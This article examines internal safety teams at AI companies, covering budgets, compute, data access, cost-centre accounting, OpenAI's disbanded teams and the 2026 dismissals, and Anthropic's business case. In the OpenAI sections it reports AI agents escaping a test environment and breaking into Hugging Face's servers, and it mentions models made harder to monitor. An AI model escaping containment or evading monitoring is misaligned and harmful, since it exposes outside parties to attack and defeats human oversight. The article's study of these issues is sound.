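# Internal safety teams at AI companies: staffing, computing power, access to data and the cost-centre problem

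## What safety teams do and why companies count them as a cost

A safety team is a group of employees at an online platform or artificial intelligence company whose main task is to find, measure or reduce the harm that the company's own products can do. The team brings in no revenue of its own. It depends on its employer for staff, computing power, data, time and the authority to act, and it often gets less than it asked for or less than executives promised in public. The best-documented disputes come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and Twitter, which became X in 2023. Most of these disputes stem from an accounting problem, because the budget shows what the team costs each year but not the harm it prevented.

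### The kinds of team

The oldest safety teams work in trust and safety, the prevention of abuse and harm on online platforms. Almost no technology company had such a team before the early 2000s, according to *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*, a history from the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA), the field's membership body. The work varies with the product. TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams* recounts that Google's teams began by catching people who gamed its search rankings, while Amazon's dealt with fraudulent listings and Facebook's with pornography and other unwanted posts. Facebook called much of this work "integrity".

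Most people in the safety field write rules, build detection software, trace networks of abusers and answer requests from the police, as Shulruff and Menking (2026) point out in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*. Outsiders tend to picture them as content moderators, the poorly paid reviewers who look at reported posts one at a time.

Responsible AI teams check AI products for unfairness, breaches of privacy and decisions that nobody can explain. People do this work at banks, manufacturers and hiring firms as well as technology companies.

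AI developers have added three more kinds of team. Alignment teams research how to make models follow human intentions, including in situations that an OpenAI job posting, quoted in the news report *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, calls "adversarial or high-stakes". Testing teams measure what a model could help someone do before the company releases it. OpenAI called this work "preparedness". Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, advertised for someone to run it, he named cyberattacks, biology and systems that can improve themselves. Misuse teams watch what customers do with a model after release. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how investigators spot suspicious activity, study the methods, work out who is behind it where the evidence allows, ban the accounts and then strengthen the company's defences.

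The boundaries between kinds of safety work are loose. Anthropic's Safeguards group, for example, writes the rules for using Claude, advises the people who train it, tests new models and bans users who abuse it.

### What a team needs from its employer

Most obviously, safety teams need people with a range of skills. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) lists specialists in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering. But some jobs can't be done just by adding people. One of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees recalled that when staff took down a copy of an Islamic State execution video around 2014 and 2015, someone would upload another. The interviewee said a thousand reviewers would not have kept up. The team needed a tool that found every matching copy at once, and it had to ask another department for engineers to build it.

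Compute, the processing power needed to train, run and test AI models, matters far more at an AI company than it did at a social network. Anthropic monitors Claude with classifiers, which are versions of Claude that read conversations as they happen and look for particular kinds of abuse. The classifiers must process trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and Anthropic describes limiting the extra computing as part of the engineering challenge. Chips running safety checks can't be used at the same time to serve customers or train the next model.

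A safety team can lack data even when everyone at the company wants it to succeed. Testing whether a hiring model treats women worse than men requires knowing which applicants are women, and the law may forbid the company to collect or use that information. Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 practitioners at 13 companies for *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, and one described collecting people's pronouns instead of their gender to get around the rule. Misuse teams face a related difficulty because the data they need comes from customers' private conversations. Anthropic uses a tool that groups conversations by broad topic, so that staff can see patterns of use while protecting privacy.

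Safety work also takes time before launch. When Anthropic tested a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, the testers found that it could help people produce and spread spam. Before releasing the tool, the company built new detection methods and a way to switch it off for suspicious accounts. This is possible only if testing starts early or the launch can wait. In a July 2026 memo that WIRED saw, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that demands on safety were rising while release cycles had "come down greatly".

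Authority means the power to delay or change a product. Many safety teams have influence but no veto. "We try not to be a gate. We try to be a steering wheel," one practitioner told Wang and colleagues, adding that a team that refuses to compromise gets ignored. Shulruff and Menking found the same complaint among trust and safety staff, who were responsible for outcomes they had limited power over.

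None of these five guarantees the others. A responsible AI team may have good statisticians but no lawful way to learn the one fact they need. A testing team may have enough staff and computing power but receive the finished model only a few days before launch. Even if it gets the weeks it asked for and finds a serious flaw, a product manager may ship the model anyway. So headcount, the figure outsiders can most easily get, is a poor guide to what a team can do.

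### Cost centres and profit centres

Large companies divide themselves into units and judge each unit's manager by its financial results. The OpenStax textbook chapter *9.3 Describe the Types of Responsibility Centers* gives the standard terms. The manager of a profit centre, such as a single Starbucks store, is responsible for both revenue and costs, while the manager of a cost centre is responsible only for costs. Higher-level managers compare the cost centre's spending with its budget and ask about the difference.

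The chapter's example is the cleaning department of an imaginary clothes shop. In a snowy December, the department goes $980 over budget, about 5%, on overtime, salt and mops. Senior managers investigate and end up praising the head cleaner, because customers had said how easy and safe it was to get into the shop, and sales were up. A cost centre can evidently get credit for its work, but here the credit depended on everybody being able to see the snow and on customers saying thank you.

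Safety teams fit better under the subtype OpenStax calls a discretionary cost centre, whose spending has no well-defined relationship to its output. The chapter's examples are human resources and accounting. A company can count the employees who attended fire-safety training, but it can't easily say what the training was worth. Managers set these budgets by judgement, and in a bad year they can cut them without any visible loss of output.

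A safety team is in a worse position than human resources because its successes can reduce other teams' revenue. Alex Stamos, who teaches trust and safety at Stanford, told students in *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design* (2026) that many executives see the function as both a cost centre and a drag on the product. It disables advertisements, blocks accounts, slows development and reduces engagement, the time and attention that users give a product. An executive with that view holds against the team both its salaries and the sales it prevented. Shulruff and Menking interviewed 47 trust and safety professionals in 2023 and 2024. The interviewees often described the same attitude, saying that colleagues treated them as a cost centre or, worse, as naysayers. These are the safety staff's own impressions, and the sample included no finance directors.

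### Why the benefit is missing from the accounts

A prevented harm cannot be observed. If a misuse team bans an account whose owner was planning a fraud, the fraud doesn't happen, and nobody can prove that it would have. A year with few incidents may mean that the team is excellent, that it was lucky, or that there was never much danger. Teams therefore use indirect measures. TSPA suggests tracking users' survey scores and the number of problems that reach regulators or the press. Stamos tells students that a key use of such measurement is to win support for investment, but that the surveys are subjective and sometimes noisy. Several responsible AI practitioners told Wang and colleagues that they could easily find a moving story about a harmed user but struggled to produce a number to go with it.

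The benefit also comes late, while a cut saves money immediately. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), the classic account of this problem, draws on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors. It treats an organisation's capability as a stock, like water in a tank, which maintenance and improvement slowly fill and neglect slowly drains. A manager who has fallen behind target can invest in capability and wait for the results, which take months for a simple machine and years for product development. Or the manager can move hours from maintenance to production, which raises output that week. Because capability drains slowly, the company then has what the paper calls a "grace period" of higher output and lower maintenance costs. When the breakdowns start, the company falls behind again, and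 the quickest remedy is to take even more hours from maintenance.

Repenning and Sterman studied process improvement in industry, so applying their model to a safety team is an analogy, though it seems a good one. Abusers invent new slurs, tricks and ways round filters, so detection software becomes outdated unless someone keeps updating it, as several of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees stressed. If a company dismisses the people who update it, the software still catches the old tricks for a while. According to MIT Sloan, Repenning has since extended the argument to safety in high-risk industries where feedback is slow.

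Moreover, much of the harm falls on people who are neither buyers nor sellers of the product, which economists call an externality. For example, someone who receives a fraudulent email written with an AI model is usually not a customer of the firm that made the model, so they can't punish the firm by cancelling a subscription.

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 742 people recruited to install a browser extension. For about half of them, the extension hid rude and abusive text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks, without telling them when the hiding began. These users spent 9% less time on Facebook, and saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. Their own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, and they spent 22% more time on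 a set of related websites that the extension did not filter. The platforms therefore lost advertising views, while other people got politer posts to read and other sites got more of users' time. The economists conclude that platforms may not capture the full benefit of curbing abuse.

The sample was small and leaned towards heavy desktop users, and a combined index of engagement moved by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation. Rudeness is also very different from the harms that alignment and testing teams worry about. Still, the experiment shows that a safety measure's value to the company can differ from its value to the public, and that one can even be positive while the other is negative.

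### An invented budget

As a made-up example, suppose a safety team costs $10 million a year and removes a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would do $2 billion of harm. Suppose also that the company would bear only $300 million of that harm, through fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and outsiders would bear the rest.

The team is worth 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million, a year to society, which is twice what it costs. It is worth 1% of $300 million, or $3 million, a year to the company, which is less than a third of what it costs. A company that counts only its own losses will cut the team, correctly calculating a gain of $7 million a year, but society as a whole will lose $10 million a year.

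The outcome turns on how much of the harm comes back to the company:

| Share of the $2 billion that the company bears | Yearly value of the team to the company | Value minus the $10 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $3 million | −$7 million |
| $1 billion | $10 million | zero |
| $2 billion | $20 million | +$10 million |

The break-even point is half the harm. Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, is the most direct way to move a company down the table. A company may well weigh the expected fine against the revenue at stake.

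Even in the bottom row, the team could still be cut. The chance of going ten years without an accident if there is no team is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, so an executive who abolishes it will probably be able to point to a decade with no accidents and $100 million saved. The 1% annual risk is also a guess. If the true figure were a tenth of that, the team would be worth $2 million a year to society and cutting it would be the right decision. Ten years without an accident would do little to show which figure was correct. Real safety teams have to argue for their budgets without knowing the figures this example assumes.

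### One department or many

A company also has to decide whether to gather its safety staff in a central department under one head or spread them across the product teams, where they report to whoever runs each product. TSPA's *Approaches to Trust & Safety* describes the trade-offs. Most large technology companies have chosen a central department, though some companies combine the two.

A central department applies the same rules across all the company's products, and one identifiable person answers for the results. That person may attend high-level meetings and speak for users there. But a separate department also has its own line in the budget, and TSPA warns that the rest of the company may come to see it as a cost centre and an obstacle to new products. Relations then turn adversarial, and product teams stop inviting the safety staff to discussions about planned services.

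Safety specialists who work inside product teams are there when the product is designed, so they don't have to wait for an invitation. But spreading them out makes safety work inconsistent. In TSPA's example, several services at one company each build their own way to report abuse, their reviewers never talk to each other, and users end up confused. A worse danger is that a specialist whose boss runs the product has a reason to go along when the boss cares only about growth. The company also still pays the specialists' salaries, which now come out of a profit centre's budget. The manager of that profit centre has a personal reason to cut them, and anyone outside is less likely to notice.

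Even a central department's influence and focus depend heavily on whom its head reports to. According to TSPA, reporting to the chief executive signals that safety is a priority. Reporting to the chief operating officer ties safety to business needs, and safety may lose when it conflicts with revenue. Reporting to the chief lawyer suggests that the team concentrates on compliance and may have little say over new products. Companies originally set up many of these teams to comply with early internet laws. Citron and Waldman argue in *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* that the whole field is now moving away from a broad effort to keep online spaces healthy and towards compliance paperwork.

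AI companies face the same choice. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety. Chen said the aim was to give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. This is the standard argument for integration, and TSPA's account suggests it has some merit. In August the company went further, dissolving its Preparedness team and giving its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Whether the staff gained a voice in launch decisions or lost an independent one depends on what happens when one of them wants to delay a launch, which an organisation chart doesn't show.

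### The objection that safety pays

All of this assumes that safety work mostly costs the company money, which companies often deny. In *Helping People Have Safe Experiences Is Best for Our Business*, Bickert (2021), then Meta's vice president of content policy, wrote that the company had "always had the commercial incentive to remove harmful content", because users don't want to see it and advertisers don't want to appear beside it. She said Meta would spend more than $5 billion on safety and security that year and had over 40,000 people working on them. She was defending the company against criticism over leaked internal documents, and her figures don't show how often any of those people could stop a product. Still, a firm that expected nothing back from safety would be unlikely to spend so much on it.

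Better support comes from *The Unbearably High Cost of Cutting Trust & Safety Corners* (Motyl and Ellingson, 2024), written by two critics of Meta who used to work there. They describe internal experiments in which Meta withheld protections against harmful content from some users for at least two years. Many of those users drifted away or quit, while users with the strongest protections became more engaged over time. This result and the apparently conflicting browser experiment can both be right, because six weeks may be long enough to see the loss in engagement but too short to see the gain. Motyl and Ellingson allow for a brief fall in engagement, and they say that Meta often resisted protective changes for that reason. Their account is second-hand and gives no effect sizes.

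Some of the practitioners who spoke to Wang and colleagues also saw a commercial case for this work. One, at a small hiring-software firm, said the firm would win no customers without the trust of the people its systems might treat unfairly. Others said their companies wanted to distinguish themselves from big technology companies that had publicly dropped their responsible AI teams.

The objection is strongest where customers notice the harm and can leave, as with spam, abuse in a feed or a biased hiring tool. It is much weaker for a rare disaster whose victims were never customers. AI companies face both kinds of harm and sell to different customers from Meta's, so the social media experiments can't settle whether the objection holds for them. Anthropic is a more direct test because it has to sell Claude while paying for its safety classifiers.

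## OpenAI's safety teams, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a safety team called Superalignment and publicly promised it a share of the company's compute. It closed the team ten months later. OpenAI has since closed or broken up several other safety teams and lost most of the people who led them. In October 2026 it dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of confidential information. Several former employees say that products took priority over safety. OpenAI says it has moved safety work closer to the models, where it can affect decisions sooner.

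### The promise to Superalignment

The Superalignment team's job was to work out how people could control a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system smarter than all humans combined. OpenAI admitted in its announcement that it had no solution and that such a system could threaten human survival. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, ran the team with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had "secured to date", to be provided over four years, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

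Promising compute made sense because this kind of research requires experiments on large models, which run on specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). In December 2023 the team published a paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, as a small-scale stand-in for people controlling a system smarter than they are.

### What the team received

About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got the promised compute. Its share came from OpenAI's ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter, and never came close to 20%. Between budget meetings, OpenAI's researchers could ask for "flex" compute, meaning extra GPU capacity for new projects. Kahn's sources said executives routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati,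 then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and the company did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. One source said the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI's four-year promise to Superalignment had to compete each quarter with other teams' need for chips. Product teams could point to customers who were already waiting, while Superalignment was studying systems that did not exist yet. Its managers therefore had trouble justifying their share of chips, as managers of a discretionary cost centre usually do with money.

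Kahn's sources all spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity (the stake in the company they had already earned), or both. OpenAI had been making departing employees sign agreements that let it take back this equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was fixing its paperwork. The sources' anonymity makes their motives hard to judge, and even if all six had belonged to the team, they would be only about a quarter of it. But they risked money by talking, and Leike made the same complaint under his own name.

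Leike resigned on 17 May 2024. He wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He had also disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024).

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five supported Leike's account and said that access got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its compute. But one source said that the team had been short of compute from the beginning.

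If the shortage began in November, it looks like a side effect of a power struggle in which the team lost its champion. If it began in July, executives probably just preferred to use the chips for other things, even though they had only recently made the public promise. Both explanations could be partly right, since the team could have started with too little computing power and later received even less. In either case, the public promise protected the team less than its champion's standing inside the company did.

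After Leike's resignation, OpenAI told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied on X, thanking Leike and writing that OpenAI needed "to keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They favoured rigorous testing of the models then in development over theoretical work on how to make future ones safe. In Kahn's account of the reply, they gave no figure for the team's compute and did not say whether the 20% promise still stood.

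### Why nobody could check the pledge

OpenAI had promised 20% of the compute it had "secured" by July 2023, without stating how much that was. To check whether the company kept the promise, an outsider would have needed to know the total and whether it included chips ordered but not received. Even the team lacked the information to check. One of Kahn's sources said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team did not know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for the first three years and most of the total in the fourth.

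Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and then used 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units in the four years of the pledge, for a total of 4,000. A fifth of what it had secured by July 2023 would be 20 units, or 0.5% of that total.

| What the 20% might mean | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total | Share of 4,000 units |
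|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| A little at first, most of it at the end | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 units every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of everything the company uses | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The bottom row shows the pledge as it is summarised in, for example, an opinion article in Lawfare, which described it as a promise of "20 percent of its computing resources". The pledge covered only compute "secured to date". The broader reading would have given the team 40 times as much compute as the top row. The size of the gap depends on how much OpenAI's compute use grew. If it had stayed at 100 units a year, the 20 units would have been 5% of the total instead of 0.5%.

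As a company's compute grows, delaying its contribution also reduces the share it has to give up. In the example, giving the team 5 units in the first year takes 5% of the company's compute, while giving it 14 units in the fourth year takes about half of 1%. A company can therefore keep its promise with a small share of its compute by postponing most of its contribution, but the researchers then spend three years without the chips they need.

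A later leak shows how little the wording ruled out. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker reported that the team got only around 1% to 2% of the compute, on the oldest hardware. If that means 1% to 2% of what OpenAI was using at the time, the team in the example received 1 or 2 units in its first year. That is well below the 5 units an even schedule would provide, but it fits the least generous schedule the team had considered, which provides 1% or 2% in the early years. Because old chips do less work per hour than new ones, a team's share of the computing can also be smaller than its share of the chips.

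OpenAI also made its commitment to the effort, which could continue without the team. As worded, the pledge runs until July 2027, and the company could in principle still claim to have met it by counting the compute that other groups use for similar research.

The refused flex requests are better evidence of neglect than any of these percentages, because they don't depend on how anyone reads the pledge. Even if OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute later, it could still have said yes when the team had an experiment ready. But Kahn doesn't say how often other teams were refused. If OpenAI was turning down everybody's requests, the refusals are stronger evidence that chips were scarce than that executives undervalued safety.

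### The teams that followed

Many of OpenAI's researchers working on longer-term safety left in the months after Superalignment closed, including another cofounder, John Schulman. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had fallen from about 30 to about 16 (Fortune, 2024). AGI means a single AI system as smart as any person. Kokotajlo was a critic counting former colleagues, and had quit because he no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to handle the technology responsibly. His figure also leaves out people who worked on nearer problems such as misuse, so OpenAI's total safety staff could have grown over the same period.

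The AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the team had been thinking about policies to help both OpenAI and society. Brundage's departure was friendlier than Leike's. He said that he expected to have more impact in the non-profit sector, where he could publish freely, and that OpenAI had offered to support his work. His reasons are still relevant to a safety team's resources, because an employer can grant or withhold the freedom to publish.

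OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team in February 2026 after 16 months and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes Mission Alignment as Superalignment's successor. That description is loose, because Mission Alignment started around October 2024, about five months after Superalignment closed.

OpenAI was also adding safety staff and programmes in the same period, so a list of closures alone would give a misleading picture of how much safety work it was doing. In February 2026 it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, the team that tested models for catastrophic risks. In April it launched a fellowship for outside researchers to do independent safety work at the company. By then it also had a programme on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe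 enough to use.

More leaders left in the summer of 2026. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, left in July as OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to The Next Web, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Chang's *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that OpenAI had said earlier that month that one of its top safety and policy executives would leave on 24 July. This was probably Achiam, who resigned four days before Gizmodo covered Heidecke's exit. Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, quit in August, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*.

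Gizmodo compared leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional rock band that keeps losing its drummers. But other parts of the company were losing leaders too. According to a Business Insider count cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), twelve executives had left OpenAI in 2026 by August, including a former finance chief. The chief revenue officer had announced her departure after eight months in the job, and the head of applications had stepped down because of illness. If executives of every kind were leaving, the departures of safety leaders are weaker evidence of how OpenAI treats safety.

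The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, but an OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The reported disbanding came weeks after OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models.

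The two sides mostly disagree about what to call the change. Neither disputes that senior staff in existing teams, who report to Jain, are now responsible for biological and cyber risks. Scandinaro moved to studying AI that improves itself, and nobody appears to have lost a job. In practice, no single team now assesses all the catastrophic risks together. A danger that falls between two specialists' fields could get less attention as a result, or the specialist in each field could work more closely with the engineers who can fix a problem.

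### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. It later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation had confirmed they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

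Korbak and Balesni had both worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had brought in METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, to examine the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at the company. On 8 October the three published an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), and each added an explanation on social media. Their accounts differ from one another:

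- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, as quoted by Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.
- Wang said that the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, she had asked the IT department to remove it, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident she told the executive within minutes.
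- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, which means keeping their written reasoning clear enough for people to follow. The letter describes this work as having the support of senior leaders, and adds that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

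All three denied being the source of a leak to The Information, a technology news site, about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the resulting article had undermined their work.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three researchers had committed a "breach of trust" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In an internal memo, OpenAI praised the researchers' contributions to safety and denied any retaliation. A spokesperson alleged a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group. But OpenAI did not directly answer when TechCrunch asked which policies the three had broken and how it protects employees who raise concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*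 (2026).

Representative Greg Casar said that OpenAI seemed to be "firing whistleblowers". That was premature, since nobody had said publicly what the information was. Both sides may also be partly right, since an employee can break a confidentiality rule for the sake of safety, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. CNBC reported that all three employees had posted in September about safety or about slowing AI development. This makes retaliation worth considering, but it's weak evidence because many of their colleagues had spoken up too. The letter mentions a petition on pacing AI development signed by 394 OpenAI employees.

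The best evidence would be the written policy that applied on the day of each alleged violation and how OpenAI treated other people who did the same thing. Even the policy may be hard to establish, because the letter describes the rules for the Hugging Face investigation as "being developed in real time". Staff whose job is to talk to outside evaluators need to know what they may tell them. The three asked OpenAI to make this clear, to keep its promise to give outside auditors a place inside the company, and not to use the firings as a reason to end its work with METR. According to the memo, OpenAI agreed with their recommendations on auditors, monitorability and openness.

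They also warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. This is plausible, since security escorting a colleague out of the building may well affect a safety researcher more than a memo that encourages raising concerns. So far, though, the only evidence is their own report.

OpenAI had similarly fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaking in April 2024, while Superalignment still existed. Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team and was an ally of Sutskever, and Izmailov had spent time on the safety team before moving to research on reasoning, according to Woo and Palazzolo in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. In that case, too, it was unclear what information they were accused of leaking.

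### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned voluntarily, and TechCrunch reported no connection between his departure and the dismissals. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October he published an essay in The Atlantic arguing that the company's "culture is broken".

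Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. He called this trial and error and argued that it "guarantees periodic failures", which get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run like nuclear power stations or busy airports, where several layers of protection and slow, careful planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) gives the passages that TechCrunch quoted.

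Robinson also wrote that in his years at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience of making aircraft fly safely or of running nuclear reactors without a meltdown. Such a gap would not be visible in a headcount, because a company could employ hundreds of excellent machine-learning researchers on safety without having anyone who had worked in an industry where an accident can kill hundreds of people.

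Robinson considered whether he should have stayed and pushed for changes in staffing and culture. He wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to think about big changes, let alone make them. Repenning and Sterman described a similar trap in manufacturing. Robinson concluded that much of the answer lies in stronger incentives for safety from outside the company.

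OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure" and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to. He listed work on security, training, outside evaluators and real-time monitoring. The statement did not address Robinson's claims about time pressure or staff backgrounds.

The comparison with nuclear power is imperfect because reactor engineers have slowly changing designs and decades of accident records, whereas a new AI model may fail in ways that appear only when people use it. Some trial and error is therefore unavoidable, and OpenAI can fairly argue that releasing models in stages reveals problems. But companies can learn from mistakes only if they can recover from them, and they usually don't know in advance how large the next one will be. The Hugging Face break-in supports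 Robinson's argument, since the agents got out during testing, before there was any release to learn from.

Robinson wrote reports for launches, so he was well placed to see how rushed they were. His essay is weaker evidence about budgets, which he may not have seen. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm and said the decision to speak out was his alone.

### Did safety lose out, or did it move?

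OpenAI's critics see the closures as a sign that the company put products ahead of safety. After Superalignment ended, the Lawfare article concluded that OpenAI was apparently no longer taking catastrophic risk seriously. Commercial pressure has grown since then. In 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman told staff to cut "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business. The company also shut down its video app, Sora.

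OpenAI's defenders can reply that a team's name matters less than where its work happens. Chen argued that the July merger would give safety staff a say earlier, while the company was still building a model. The Next Web criticised the change but noted that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. Most of the reported reorganisations moved people to other jobs at OpenAI without dismissing them.

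The strongest evidence on this side is that OpenAI has held back valuable products. In early August 2026, just after the reported break-up of Preparedness, it slowed work on its next model because the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company itself called critical. In the week of the dismissals, it said it was scrapping the planned launch of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. A company that always put products first would have shipped both. However, the decisions don't show that the reorganisation helped, because OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. In the week OpenAI scrapped the launch, the New York Times also reported that the company's executives had brushed aside employees' warnings.

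According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review 50 petabytes of records for unauthorised activity by its agents. Over a full year that would come to more than $180 million, a little under half of 1% of the company's annualised revenue of $40 billion. This is a large sum for safety, but it pays for finding out what went wrong, so it is weak evidence of how much OpenAI spends on prevention.

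The two explanations probably fit different kinds of safety work. For research on controlling much more capable future systems, the evidence favours the critics. Executives refused Superalignment's requests for chips while the team was still intact, so a plan to move its staff to more useful work can't explain the refusals. Altman and Brockman then said openly that they preferred to test the models in development, and many of the people who did the longer-term research left. Testing for biological and cyber risks seems to have kept its staff and some power to affect launches. It is still unclear whether this testing has more influence than it did before the reorganisation.

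Evidence that could settle the question mostly sits in OpenAI's own records:

- **Compute.** A log of how much each team requested and received every quarter would show whether safety requests fared worse than others, and whether they did better after a merger. The share would have to be of the company's current compute, for the reason the invented example shows.
- **People.** OpenAI could follow the roughly 25 Superalignment researchers, and the staff of each later team, for a year after their reassignment. If most of them were still doing safety research, the work had moved. If they were improving products or had left, it had shrunk.
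- **Time.** Chen promised safety staff an earlier role. If he delivered it, they should now get access to a new model more weeks before its launch than they did before July 2026.
- **Delays.** The company could count how often safety staff asked to postpone a launch and how often they got their way. A low number of requests would be ambiguous, since it could mean that the models were safe or that people had stopped asking.

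In September, Altman promised to give outside auditors "ongoing, employee-like access." If that access covers budgets and launch decisions as well as the models, the auditors could check these records without publishing trade secrets.

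## Anthropic and the business case for safety

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company presents safety as part of what it sells. If safety helps sell Claude, the people who work on it bring in revenue, and Anthropic has less reason than its rivals to see them as a cost. On 26 October 2026 the company filed to go public, so it had to tell investors what could help or hurt the business. The evidence supports only part of the business case for safety. Customers have good reason to pay for models that work reliably, but they can't see most of the work that protects other people. Anthropic argues that some safeguards may be impossible unless the whole industry acts.

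### Would customers pay for it?

The business case for safety consists of four claims: customers pay for more reliable models, safety research improves products, a good safety record wins regulators' trust, and such a record attracts staff.

inter.capital, an investor's website, lists Anthropic's legal structure and steady output of safety research among the things that help sell Claude to regulated industries. That is plausible, since a bank that must justify its software to a regulator may well prefer a supplier that publishes its test results. But the same page lists coding first among Claude's strengths, and puts Claude's share of businesses' AI coding work at between 42% and 54%, against about 21% for OpenAI. A firm that buys Claude for coding also gets the safety work, whether or not it would have paid for it.

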